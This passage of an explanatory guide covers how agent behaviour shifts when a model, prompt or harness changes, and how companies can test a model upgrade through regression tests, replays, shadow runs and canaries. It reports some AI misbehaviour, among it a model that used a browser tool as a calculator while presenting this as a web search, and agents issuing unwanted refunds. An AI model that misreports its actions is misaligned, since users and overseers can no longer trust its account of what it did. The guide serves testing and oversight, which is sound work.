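Anthropic's account is weak in a different way, because no customer can check its statement that the underlying models and the service that runs them were unaffected. But the company admits to three faults of its own, and it gives dates and a fix for each that users could compare with their experience.

### A reviewer's prompt in Codex

OpenAI had to reverse a change to its coding agent, Codex, in July 2026. *Codex CLI v0.144.0 Release Guide* (2026) explains that users can have a second agent, Guardian, handle approvals instead of being interrupted. After a regression, where something that used to work had got worse, version 0.144.2 restored Guardian's earlier review prompt and tool behaviour.

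The newsletter *Your Agent Changed Under the Model Name* (2026) reports this reversal and several other changes to OpenAI's service. OpenAI undid an increase in context size (the amount of text the model can take into account) because it used up more of customers' allowances than intended. It also rolled back experiments with reasoning effort and adjusted unexpectedly heavy use of multiple agents. These details come from an OpenAI engineer's post on X. The newsletter warns that the Guardian reversal confirms only one fault, not every change that users reported. It doesn't describe what Guardian had done wrong, so there is much less detail about this case than about the one at Anthropic.

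Administrators can easily overlook an automated reviewer, even though it is part of the deployment. If a new review prompt made the reviewer block twice as many of the ticket agent's refunds, counting attempted refunds as well as refusals would help show whether the agent itself had changed. A stricter reviewer leaves the number of attempts roughly the same, apart from any retries.

### Working out which part was responsible

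A company can only compare versions it has recorded. *Your Agent Changed Under the Model Name* recommends storing the harness, prompts, context policy, reasoning effort, routing (which model receives which request), tool policy and review policy with every test and every live session. The exact model version and the group of users should also be recorded.

With these records, the company can first compare sessions that a change affected with sessions that it didn't. The reasoning bug in Claude Code affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A team could have compared resumed sessions with uninterrupted ones from the same week, with the same model and users. A difference between them would have led the team to suspect that resuming a session was involved, long before anyone read the code.

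Dates are weaker evidence because several changes may fit the same week, as the hidden reasoning and the lower effort setting did. They can still rule out a change that came after the behaviour began.

A 2 × 2 comparison separates the effects of two changes made together. Suppose the household-goods company moves its ticket agent to a new model and, at the same time, switches to a shorter system prompt that includes the line "Settle tickets without unnecessary questions." Wrong refunds rise from 10 to 40 per 1,000 tickets. The team runs 1,000 past tickets through all four combinations of old and new model and prompt, using a test copy of the payment system.

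| Wrong refunds per 1,000 tickets | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 12 |
| New model | 14 | 40 |

Changing only the model adds 4 wrong refunds, and changing only the prompt adds 2. If the two effects simply added up, the new deployment would make 10 + 4 + 2 = 16. It makes 40, so the other 24 appear only when the new model and the new prompt are together. Statisticians call this an interaction:

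40 − 14 − 12 + 10 = 24

The old model mostly kept asking customers for missing details despite the new line in the prompt. The new model follows the line more closely and pays instead of asking. Most of the problem comes from the two changes together, so restoring either the old model or the old prompt removes most of it. The company would probably keep the new model and delete the line.

Testing fewer combinations could have misled the team. If it had tried each change separately on the old deployment, it would have expected 16 wrong refunds and gone ahead. If it had started from the new deployment and restored one part at a time, it would have found that the old prompt removes 26 errors and the old model removes 28. These figures add up to 54, which is 24 more than the actual increase of 30, because both include the same 24 errors.

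The counts also vary by chance. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the interaction is about the square root of the sum of the four counts, √76 ≈ 8.7, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24 ± 17, or 7 to 41. The interaction is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The differences of 4 and 2 are too small to distinguish from chance with 1,000 tickets.

Anthropic made part of a similar comparison when it tested the instruction to write less. It ran the prompt with and without the instruction on two models, and the instruction lowered the score by 3% on both. This suggests that the instruction itself caused the drop, with no sign that its effect depended on the model. The result applies only to the one test that showed a drop, and the effect could still differ between models on other kinds of work.

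#### Replaying the same inputs

Running every combination on the same inputs keeps differences between tickets out of the comparison. Anthropic did this on a small scale with the code change that had introduced the reasoning bug. It gave the change to its automated code reviewer again, with all the surrounding code the reviewer needed. Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. Anthropic doesn't report how often it ran each model, so the difference could be partly luck.

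When OpenAI replayed past failures, it could not guarantee that the model would attempt the same action again, because the model's behaviour varies and the reconstructed environments were imperfect. If nothing goes wrong in a replay, that may only mean the agent took a different route. Testers can address this by running each case several times and counting how often the agent reaches the dangerous point and how often a safeguard stops it there.

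Conversations are also difficult to replay. If the old model refunded a customer immediately and the new one asks for her order number, the old ticket contains no answer. The team can stop the replay there and record the question as the result, or have another model play the customer. Simulating the customer allows longer tests, but the simulated customer may give more helpful answers than a real one would.

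#### Switching one part back

A company can also restore one component to its earlier version in live use and see whether the behaviour returns to normal. Doing this for a random half of the tickets is better than doing it for all of them, because the two versions then run side by side. Some customers will get the worse version, so this method suits small, repairable errors. If the harm is serious, the company should first withdraw the whole change and then look for the cause on a test system.

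If restoring one part doesn't fix the problem, that part may still be one of its causes. In Claude Code, the medium default and the reasoning bug overlapped from 26 March to 7 April. A user who set effort back to high on 1 April would still have had a forgetful agent in any session resumed after an hour, and might have wrongly concluded that the effort setting made no difference.

With more than two changes, testing every combination soon takes many tests, since five changed components have 2^5 = 32 combinations. A team can instead revert half of the changes, see whether the behaviour goes away, and keep halving the group that contains the cause. This finds a single cause among sixteen changes in four rounds. It works less well when two changes cause trouble only together, because the search is likely to stop at one of them and wrongly rule out the other.

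Some parts are outside the customer's control. The provider may have retired the old model, or the old harness may need adjustments before it can call the new one. OpenAI's changes to its own service took effect without customers installing anything. In those cases, a customer can show that the agent's behaviour changed while the customer's own settings stayed the same, but only the provider can identify the cause.

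### Gradual change across many users

If the model alone determined how an agent behaves, behaviour across many users should shift with each new model. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked for such shifts in how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The 99.9th percentile of these durations nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

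The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that several things contributed, including more trust among experienced users, more ambitious tasks and product improvements. The median stretch of work hardly changed, staying between 40 and 55 seconds.

Anthropic's plot is evidence against the idea that every new model causes a sudden jump in autonomy, but it is weaker evidence about any one deployment. The plot shows a seven-day rolling average, which spreads a jump over a week, and users don't all switch models on the same day. The measure also combines opposing effects, since a more capable model may take on longer tasks but finish each one faster. If a company switches all its users at once, the same upgrade could cause an abrupt change.

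Time is also a poor measure of which actions an agent takes. If a new model began refunding tickets without order numbers, its sessions might be no longer than before. Persistence led OpenAI's long-running model to take a new kind of action, and a chart of working times would have shown the persistence but not the pull request.

As users gained experience, they more often let Claude Code run with full automatic approval. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still paying attention. Many seem to have moved from approving each step to intervening when something looked wrong.

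When a company compares its logs from before and after an upgrade, three months of staff practice can look like an effect of the new model. Comparing staff who joined at different times but use the same model in the same week would help to separate the effect of practice from that of the model. Likewise, if the billing desk starts to approve refunds automatically around the time of the upgrade, more refunds will go through regardless of which model is running.

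The autonomy figures cover only one provider's coding product from late 2025 to early 2026, when its user base was growing quickly. After mid-January, the longest autonomous stretches became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that this may be because the number of users doubled by mid-February and because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. If a change in users can shorten these stretches, it can also hide the effect of a new model.

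### What companies report after replacing a model

In October 2026, the technology publication VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports that 47% of them had replaced the model in a live system in the year before the survey while keeping the application around it.

| Among respondents whose companies had replaced a model | Share |
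|---|---|
| The change took a few weeks or more of extra engineering | 70% |
| It took more than a month (included in the 70%) | 36% |
| It took almost no effort | 13% |
| The new model performed as well as the old one or better | 55% |
| Performance fell and they reworked the application, or they went back to the old model | 45% |

These percentages may be imprecise. The June survey in the same series had 101 self-selected respondents, according to VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*. If the October survey was about the same size, only about 47 people answered the questions in the table. The 13% would then represent six people, and the 70% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points even with a random sample. People who had struggled with a replacement may also have been more likely to answer.

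VentureBeat didn't ask why companies replaced their models or whether the new ones were cheaper. A company that moves to a smaller model to save money may expect some loss of quality, which is different from an upgrade that goes wrong. VentureBeat also didn't ask which parts needed rework, so the survey doesn't show whether the time went to prompts, tools or tests.

Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, told Marshall that engineers tailor their software to the model they start with, so a newer model often doesn't give better results in it. He expects the harness to matter more than the choice among leading models, and Box now tests harnesses and models together. PayPal's engineers had fine-tuned a model, training it further on the company's own examples. Ren Zhang, who leads AI products there, told Marshall they would have to repeat that work for each new model,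 which was one reason the company decided to do less fine-tuning.

Other data suggest that switching is quick. On a service that the web-hosting company Vercel runs to connect applications with models, use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of its launch, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models*. This is compatible with VentureBeat's finding, because VentureBeat asked only about replacements inside existing applications. Vercel measures where requests and spending go, so a team that tries a new model on a new project adds to the new model's figures even if its older application stays on the old one. Vercel also profits from easy switching, and its customers may be unusually quick to try new models.

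Neither source measures unwanted actions. For example, a company could truthfully count itself among the 55% if its new model settled tickets as well as the old one but also started paying refunds that nobody had considered.

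## Bringing a new model version into a running deployment

A company should prepare for its next model before the provider forces it to switch. In VentureBeat's survey, most respondents whose companies had replaced a model reported weeks of extra engineering, and some providers give only weeks of notice. Suppose all ninety support staff now use the ticket agent, which handles 5,000 tickets a week on a pinned model, and the company wants to move to a newer version. It can do so in seven steps, starting with checks that can't affect customers.

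### Step 1: Find out when the model can change

The company first lists every place where its software names a model and notes whether each name is a pin or an alias. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains how to export past usage by model and by API key, the credential an application uses to call the provider. The export can reveal a forgotten script.

In the coding tool Claude Code, users can select a model by alias or by full name, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*. An alias points to the version Anthropic recommends for the service the user connects through, and that version changes over time. The developer recca0120 (2026) reports in *How to Add Old Models to Claude Code /model Picker* that the `opus` alias switched to Opus 4.7 without notice on the day the model launched. The developer calculates that the new model used up the plan's allowance 2.4 times as fast.

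An administrator can prevent such a switch by specifying the full model name, or by setting an environment variable that fixes which model the alias refers to. She can also limit the models that users may choose, but without the variable, a user who picks "Default" may still get the newest release. A sample settings file from the security company Cato Networks contains both the model and the agent's permissions, so anyone who changes the model can see the permissions it will have.

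In ChatGPT, OpenAI makes more of these decisions. It regularly adds and retires models, and its *What to expect when models change* warns that even subtle changes may affect workflows. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described a system that can switch to another model for a single message when a conversation becomes sensitive (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also describe an update to the style and quality of GPT-5.2 Instant that kept the same model name in ChatGPT and in the API that other software calls.

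The company should therefore log both the model it requested and the model named in each response. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a forum user who noticed slower and different behaviour turned on logging and found that a response named `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`. This is one person's report, but any customer can make the same check.

The retirement date is the final deadline for an upgrade. OpenAI, Anthropic and the hosting company DigitalOcean give different amounts of notice.

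| Provider and type of model | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available models | 6 months |
| OpenAI, specialised variants such as Codex models | 3 months |
| OpenAI, preview models | As little as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic, publicly released models | 60 days |
| DigitalOcean, models on its platform | 14 days |

OpenAI may shorten its notice periods for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic's customers should plan for the minimum of 60 days' notice, because each of the five retirement dates it announced between February and November 2026 came with 60 to 62 days. Anthropic also publishes the earliest date it might retire each current model. For `claude-sonnet-4-6`, this is 17 February 2027, so the notice could arrive as early as 19 December 2026.

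An alias stops working when the model behind it is retired. OpenAI lists both the alias `gpt-5` and the dated version `gpt-5-2025-08-07` for shutdown on 11 December 2026. Requests to a retired model usually fail instead of going to a replacement. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of its automation product that any workflow using Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 would fail after that date.

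Companies that use a model through another service may have less time to upgrade. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Claude service set their own schedules, and Anthropic advises cloud customers not to rely on an email from it. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* gave 1 May as the deprecation date for Claude Opus 4 on its data platform, about six weeks before Anthropic retired the model.

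### Step 2: Remove permissions the agent doesn't need

The company compares the agent's permissions with the list of actions from its weekly reviews and decides which permissions to keep.

| Permission | Use by the old model | Decision before the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the account of the customer who wrote | Daily | Keep |
| Cancel an order that has already left the warehouse | Never | Require approval |
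| Find every customer who bought a product | Never | Remove |
| Send one message to many customers | Never | Remove |

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a way for financial institutions to manage agents, and it similarly treats unused tools as a risk. Its risk score counts the tools an agent has, weighted by how much harm each could do, regardless of how often the agent calls them.

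The company may still need a permission the agent hasn't used. For example, a safety recall could require a message to everyone who bought a lamp. Staff can then send the message themselves or turn the permission on for the day.

It is best to remove permissions while the old model is still running. If the agent then fails to complete some tickets, a missing permission is the likely cause.

### Step 3: Run regression tests on actions as well as answers

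A regression test reruns a fixed set of cases after a change to see whether earlier behaviour still holds. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends building the set from core tasks and past failures. The company reruns it whenever it changes the model, the prompt templates or much of the reference material. The tests check for broken rules rather than identical text, since two good replies can use different words.

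Zhou developed the framework around an assistant that answers questions about clinical research software. An agent also needs rules about its actions. Suppose both models end the lamp ticket with "We have refunded your $14," but the old model looked up the account and found two charges before refunding one, while the new model issued the refund before looking up the account. Both would pass a test that checked only the reply.

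For this ticket, the company could require that the agent:

- looks up the customer's account before requesting a refund
- requests exactly one refund, of $14, on order 88213
- opens no other customer's account
- makes no more than six tool calls.

A simple program can check the log against these rules, so no model has to grade the session. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the current and new models and compare outputs, speed and cost before switching. For an agent, the company should also compare the actions each model takes.

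Each case needs several runs per model. If the new model makes a certain mistake in 10% of its attempts at a ticket, the chance of seeing it at least once is 10% with one run, 41% with five and 88% with twenty.

A few failures in repeated runs can also be due to chance. Suppose the old model passes a case in ten out of ten runs and the new model passes in seven. If the two models were equally reliable, all three failures would come from the same model about 21% of the time. The company should run the case more often before it blames the upgrade. However, if the new model opens another customer's account even once, someone should read that session.

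Some developers try to reduce variation between runs by setting the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. But Anthropic's newer models reject any temperature other than the default, and the October 2026 version of Anthropic's API removes the setting. Chawla and Koul (2026) note in *Chronicle* that a model's output can vary even at a temperature of zero.

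The company should also keep its own copy of the tests. OpenAI scheduled its Evals tools, which customers used for this kind of testing, to shut down on 30 November 2026.

### Step 4: Replay recorded sessions

Recorded sessions contain situations that nobody thought of when writing the tests. The company can use these sessions to check its controls or see how the new model responds.

#### Checking a control against a recorded mistake

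Chawla and Koul, who work at Microsoft, built Chronicle to turn a past failure into a repeatable test. Its method, cut-point replay, has four steps:

1. A developer marks the points where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses which part of the program runs next.
2. During a real session, Chronicle saves the input and output at each of these points, along with details such as the model version.
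3. The developer chooses which points will run again with new code. The others will return their saved outputs.
4. Chronicle replays the session, and a test checks what the agent did.

In one of the paper's examples, a ticket agent mistakes an order number for an amount of money and requests a refund of $88,213 for order 88213. The company then adds a limit to the refund tool. To test the limit, Chronicle returns the model's saved request, which reproduces the mistake exactly, and the refund tool runs with its new code on a test copy of the payment system. The test passes if the tool refuses the refund.

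Chawla and Koul tried this on six incidents, including a message sent to too many people and the deletion of a live file. In all six, the test failed on the faulty code and passed on both the repaired code and a harmless edit. Replaying every step from the record did not distinguish the versions, because the tool never ran.

The researchers also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. The tests caught 51 of them. Another 110 made no difference to the recorded case, and 31 altered only details that the tests were designed to ignore. None of the missed changes allowed the recorded unsafe action. These results show that the mechanism works, but the researchers wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together and used simulated model responses.

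Before an upgrade, such tests confirm that the controls would stop a known bad request, whichever model makes it. They can't cover actions the old model never attempted, because no recordings of them exist, so a tester has to write those requests by hand.

#### Forecasting behaviour from past conversations

A company has to let a new model respond to see what it would do. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this with conversations from its previous model. OpenAI used the same approach to test GPT-6 Astra on past Codex tasks.

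1. OpenAI picks random user messages from recent conversations, keeps everything up to each message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Another model counts the known kinds, which gives a forecast for each.
5. After the release, OpenAI makes the same counts on real conversations and compares them with the forecasts.

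OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to forecast rates of misbehaviour before release. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might have been 15 or 6.7. OpenAI also compared this replay method with its usual tests on difficult prompts, in 13 cases where the rate of misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay method predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, compared with 7 for the usual tests.

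But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that it would misbehave as often as the model before it. The replay forecasts were closer than that assumption for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, mostly those whose rates had changed a lot. The worst forecast was for using the browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later found 35.2.

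Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and the real service. Williams and colleagues found this by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, where any difference had to come from the replay or from chance. The ticket company can do the same with its old model before it tests a new one. If the old model refunds 15% of tickets in the log but 20% in the replay, the company should fix the replay first.

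Agents are harder to replay because they use tools, and an untested model shouldn't act on live systems. OpenAI replayed 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff with a second model simulating the tools' results. This simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to some services. A third model then tried to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked this extra material and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

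In OpenAI's testing before release, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. OpenAI doesn't expect its testing method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At one message per ticket, the household-goods company would take about 40 weeks to receive that many messages.

#### When the new model leaves the recorded path

Replay works less well once the new model does something the old one didn't, because the log only contains results for lookups the old model made. If the new model makes the same choice as the old one at 90% of steps, and the steps are independent, about 35% of sessions will still match the log after ten steps (0.9^10).

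Chronicle returns saved results according to the name of the tool and the number of times the agent has called it. If the old model looked up two accounts and the new one looks up a third, Chronicle has no result to return and the replay stops with an error. Chronicle doesn't detect when the agent makes the same calls in a different order. If the new model looked up a different customer, Chronicle would presumably return the recorded customer's data, which would make the rest of the session meaningless.

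OpenAI's simulator can invent a result for a new call, so the session can continue. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original session is less useful to the simulator when the new model takes a substantially different path. The results are therefore least reliable in sessions where the two models behave most differently.

A replay that stops early can still be informative, because it shows the first action that differs from the log. Suppose 500 replays stop early. In 300 the new model looks up an extra account, in 150 it asks the customer a question, and in 50 it requests a refund that the old model didn't. The reviewer would examine the 50 refund requests first.

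### Step 5: Run the new model in the shadow of the old one

In a shadow run, the new model works on current tickets while the old one keeps serving customers. Zhou recommends this for high-risk uses, and says staff should record the new model's outputs but not act on them.

For an agent, the harness lets the new model read accounts but intercepts any action that would change something and returns a simulated result. If the harness returns a failure for a refund, the model may look for another way to pay the customer, and the session no longer resembles normal use. Returning success is better, but the harness then has to show the simulated refund whenever the model looks up that account again.

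Both models should work from the account as it was when the ticket arrived. Otherwise, if the old model has already refunded the $14, the new one will find the refund and conclude that the customer is owed nothing.

A week of this would give the company 5,000 sessions in which both models worked on the same tickets. The main drawbacks are a second bill for the model and the time needed to build the interception. Customers and staff never respond to the new model, so the comparison is most reliable for the early part of each session. Reading can also cause harm, because an agent that opens a web page can send information to the page's owner. The shadow run therefore needs the same limits on websites as live use.

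### Step 6: Start a canary with fewer permissions

In a canary, the new version's actions take effect for a small share of tickets. The company should choose customers at random and keep each one on the same version. The new version also needs its own memory, so that neither version uses what the other has stored.

The canary should have narrower permissions than the old version. For example, the company could give the new model 10% of tickets, require approval for all its refunds and stop it once its refunds reach $50 in a day. Zhou also advises deciding in advance which conditions will stop a limited rollout.

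These limits block some refunds, so the company should compare the refunds each model attempts. When those look right, it can restore the permissions one at a time.

#### How many sessions the comparison needs

Suppose the old model takes an unwanted action in 0.5% of sessions, and the company wants to know whether the new model does so in 1.0%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal, and it wants an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting a real doubling. Writing the two rates as p₁ and p₂, the number of sessions needed for each version is approximately:

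n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.005 and 0.01, this gives:

n ≈ 7.85 × 0.014875 ÷ 0.000025 ≈ 4,700

The old model would then take about 23 unwanted actions on average, and the new one about 47. A canary that receives 10% of 5,000 weekly tickets runs 500 sessions a week, so it would need more than nine weeks.

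| Old rate | New rate | Sessions per version | Weeks at 500 sessions a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 2% | 860 | 2 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 4,700 | 9 |
| 0.05% | 0.1% | 47,000 | 94 |

The company can shorten the canary a little because the old model still handles 90% of tickets and provides far more data than the formula assumes. With that extra data, the canary needs about 3,300 sessions, or just under seven weeks. Giving the new model half the tickets would provide 4,700 sessions in about two weeks, but would expose five times as many customers to it each week.

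Repeated sessions by the same people raise all these figures. Somebody also has to check each session for an unwanted action. With thousands of sessions, this is practical only if software can detect the action from the log, as it can with a refund issued without an earlier account lookup.

#### What a small organisation can do instead

A company that handles 100 tickets a week would need 94 weeks to run 4,700 tickets on each version, and its model might be retired before then.

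Changes in common behaviour are easier to detect than changes in rare harms. If the old model looks up the account before 95% of refunds and the new one does so before only 85%, about 140 refunds per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. This comparison doesn't directly measure rare harms, but a drop in account checks is a good reason to investigate.

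Another way to compare models is to run awkward past tickets through each one repeatedly. Running thirty tickets twenty times each gives 600 runs per model, but it doesn't measure how often such tickets arrive. The weekly review will still flag any new type of action in live use.

A company without its own records could start from public data. OpenAI used five of its models to replay roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public chat dataset. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and don't involve a company's tools, so they are more useful for testing a chatbot than a ticket agent.

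None of this would reliably detect a change in the agent's error rate from 0.5% to 1.0%, so a small company should rely more on firm limits. If the agent can pay out at most $100 a day, the company can tolerate not knowing the exact error rate.

### Step 7: Widen access and keep the old version ready

If the canary passes its gates, the company can use the new model for a quarter of tickets, then half, then all of them. It should keep the old version ready to take over, with its own prompt and settings, because a prompt rewritten for the new model may not suit the old one.

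The old version is useful as a fallback only while the provider still offers it. A company that waited for Anthropic's 60-day retirement notice before starting a nine-week canary would lose the old model before the comparison ended. It should therefore also run the regression tests on a second model with a later retirement date, to have another fallback.

### How much to test after each version change

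Narayanan and Nagaraj propose the strictest policy. When a provider releases a new version, the institution immediately suspends the affected agent and discards the baseline it used to monitor the agent's reasoning. It then builds a new baseline from at least 500 recorded chains of reasoning for the riskiest agents, 200 for the middle tier and 50 for the lowest. People must review at least 10% of these chains. The agent returns to service only after passing its tests again, and agents in the two riskier tiers can't get an exemption.

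This policy suits a model that changes without warning, because the institution would otherwise be running something it hadn't tested. With a pinned model, the company can keep using the old version while it tests the new one, so suspending the agent brings little benefit. At three minutes saved per ticket, each day of suspension adds 50 hours of staff work.

The evidence for the policy is also thin. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their framework on 17 simulated agents, using artificial data in place of real reasoning, and the simulation didn't include a change of model. Their monitoring compares the average of recent reasoning with the baseline, so a rare new action might hardly change the average. Even 500 sessions have only a 39% chance of containing an action that occurs once in a thousand sessions. A company that rents its model may not be able to collect the reasoning. Williams and colleagues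 note that OpenAI doesn't make its models' raw chain of thought public.

Zhou's policy is more flexible. The company runs the regression tests at every model change, but puts most of its effort into behaviour that could do serious harm, and adds shadow runs and limited rollouts for high-risk uses. This takes less work, but leaves more to the judgement of whoever rates the risk. If that person rates the ticket agent by what the old model did, they may underestimate the harm its permissions allow. Zhou bases the framework on earlier research and on work with one product, and doesn't measure whether it prevents failures.

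Microsoft advises teams to release exactly the version they tested. A team following this advice wouldn't test a pinned model and then deploy an alias, or change the prompt after the last test. The advice doesn't specify how much testing is enough, so a company can combine it with either of the other policies.

The ticket company would do well to pin the model and run the regression tests on every new version it considers. An agent that only drafts replies could then go straight to a short canary, while one that pays refunds should go through all seven steps. If the company discovers that its provider has changed the model without warning, it should suspend refunds and let the agent keep drafting replies while the company runs the tests.

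### Upgrading now or waiting

The main reason to stay on an old model is that the company knows how it behaves, and its staff and controls have adapted to the model's usual mistakes.

Waiting also has a downside if the new model is better. In OpenAI's office tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra caused far fewer unintended outcomes than GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that stayed on the older model to avoid new mistakes might have had more mistakes overall. Its knowledge of the old model also becomes less useful as new products and policies bring in different tickets.

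Upgrading at every opportunity has the opposite problem. Anthropic's retirement list includes five Opus models, from 4.6 to 5.5, whose earliest retirement dates are about eight weeks apart on average. If the company deploying the agent adopted models at that pace, its nine-week canary would still be running when the next model arrived, so it would always be comparing a new model with one it hardly knew.

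Skipping versions avoids this, but each upgrade then brings more changes at once. The company has to read the migration guide for every version it skipped, because their changes will also be new to its agent.

A fixed schedule is usually better than either extreme. The ticket company could consider an upgrade twice a year and make an exception if a new version fixes a fault that is harming its customers. It should also count back from the retirement date to decide when to start. A week of tests and replays, a week of shadow running, nine weeks of canary and a month with the old model in reserve come to about 15 weeks, so four months leaves a little room for delays. For `claude-sonnet-4-6`, that means starting in mid-October 2026, two months before the earliest date on which Anthropic would have to announce the retirement.
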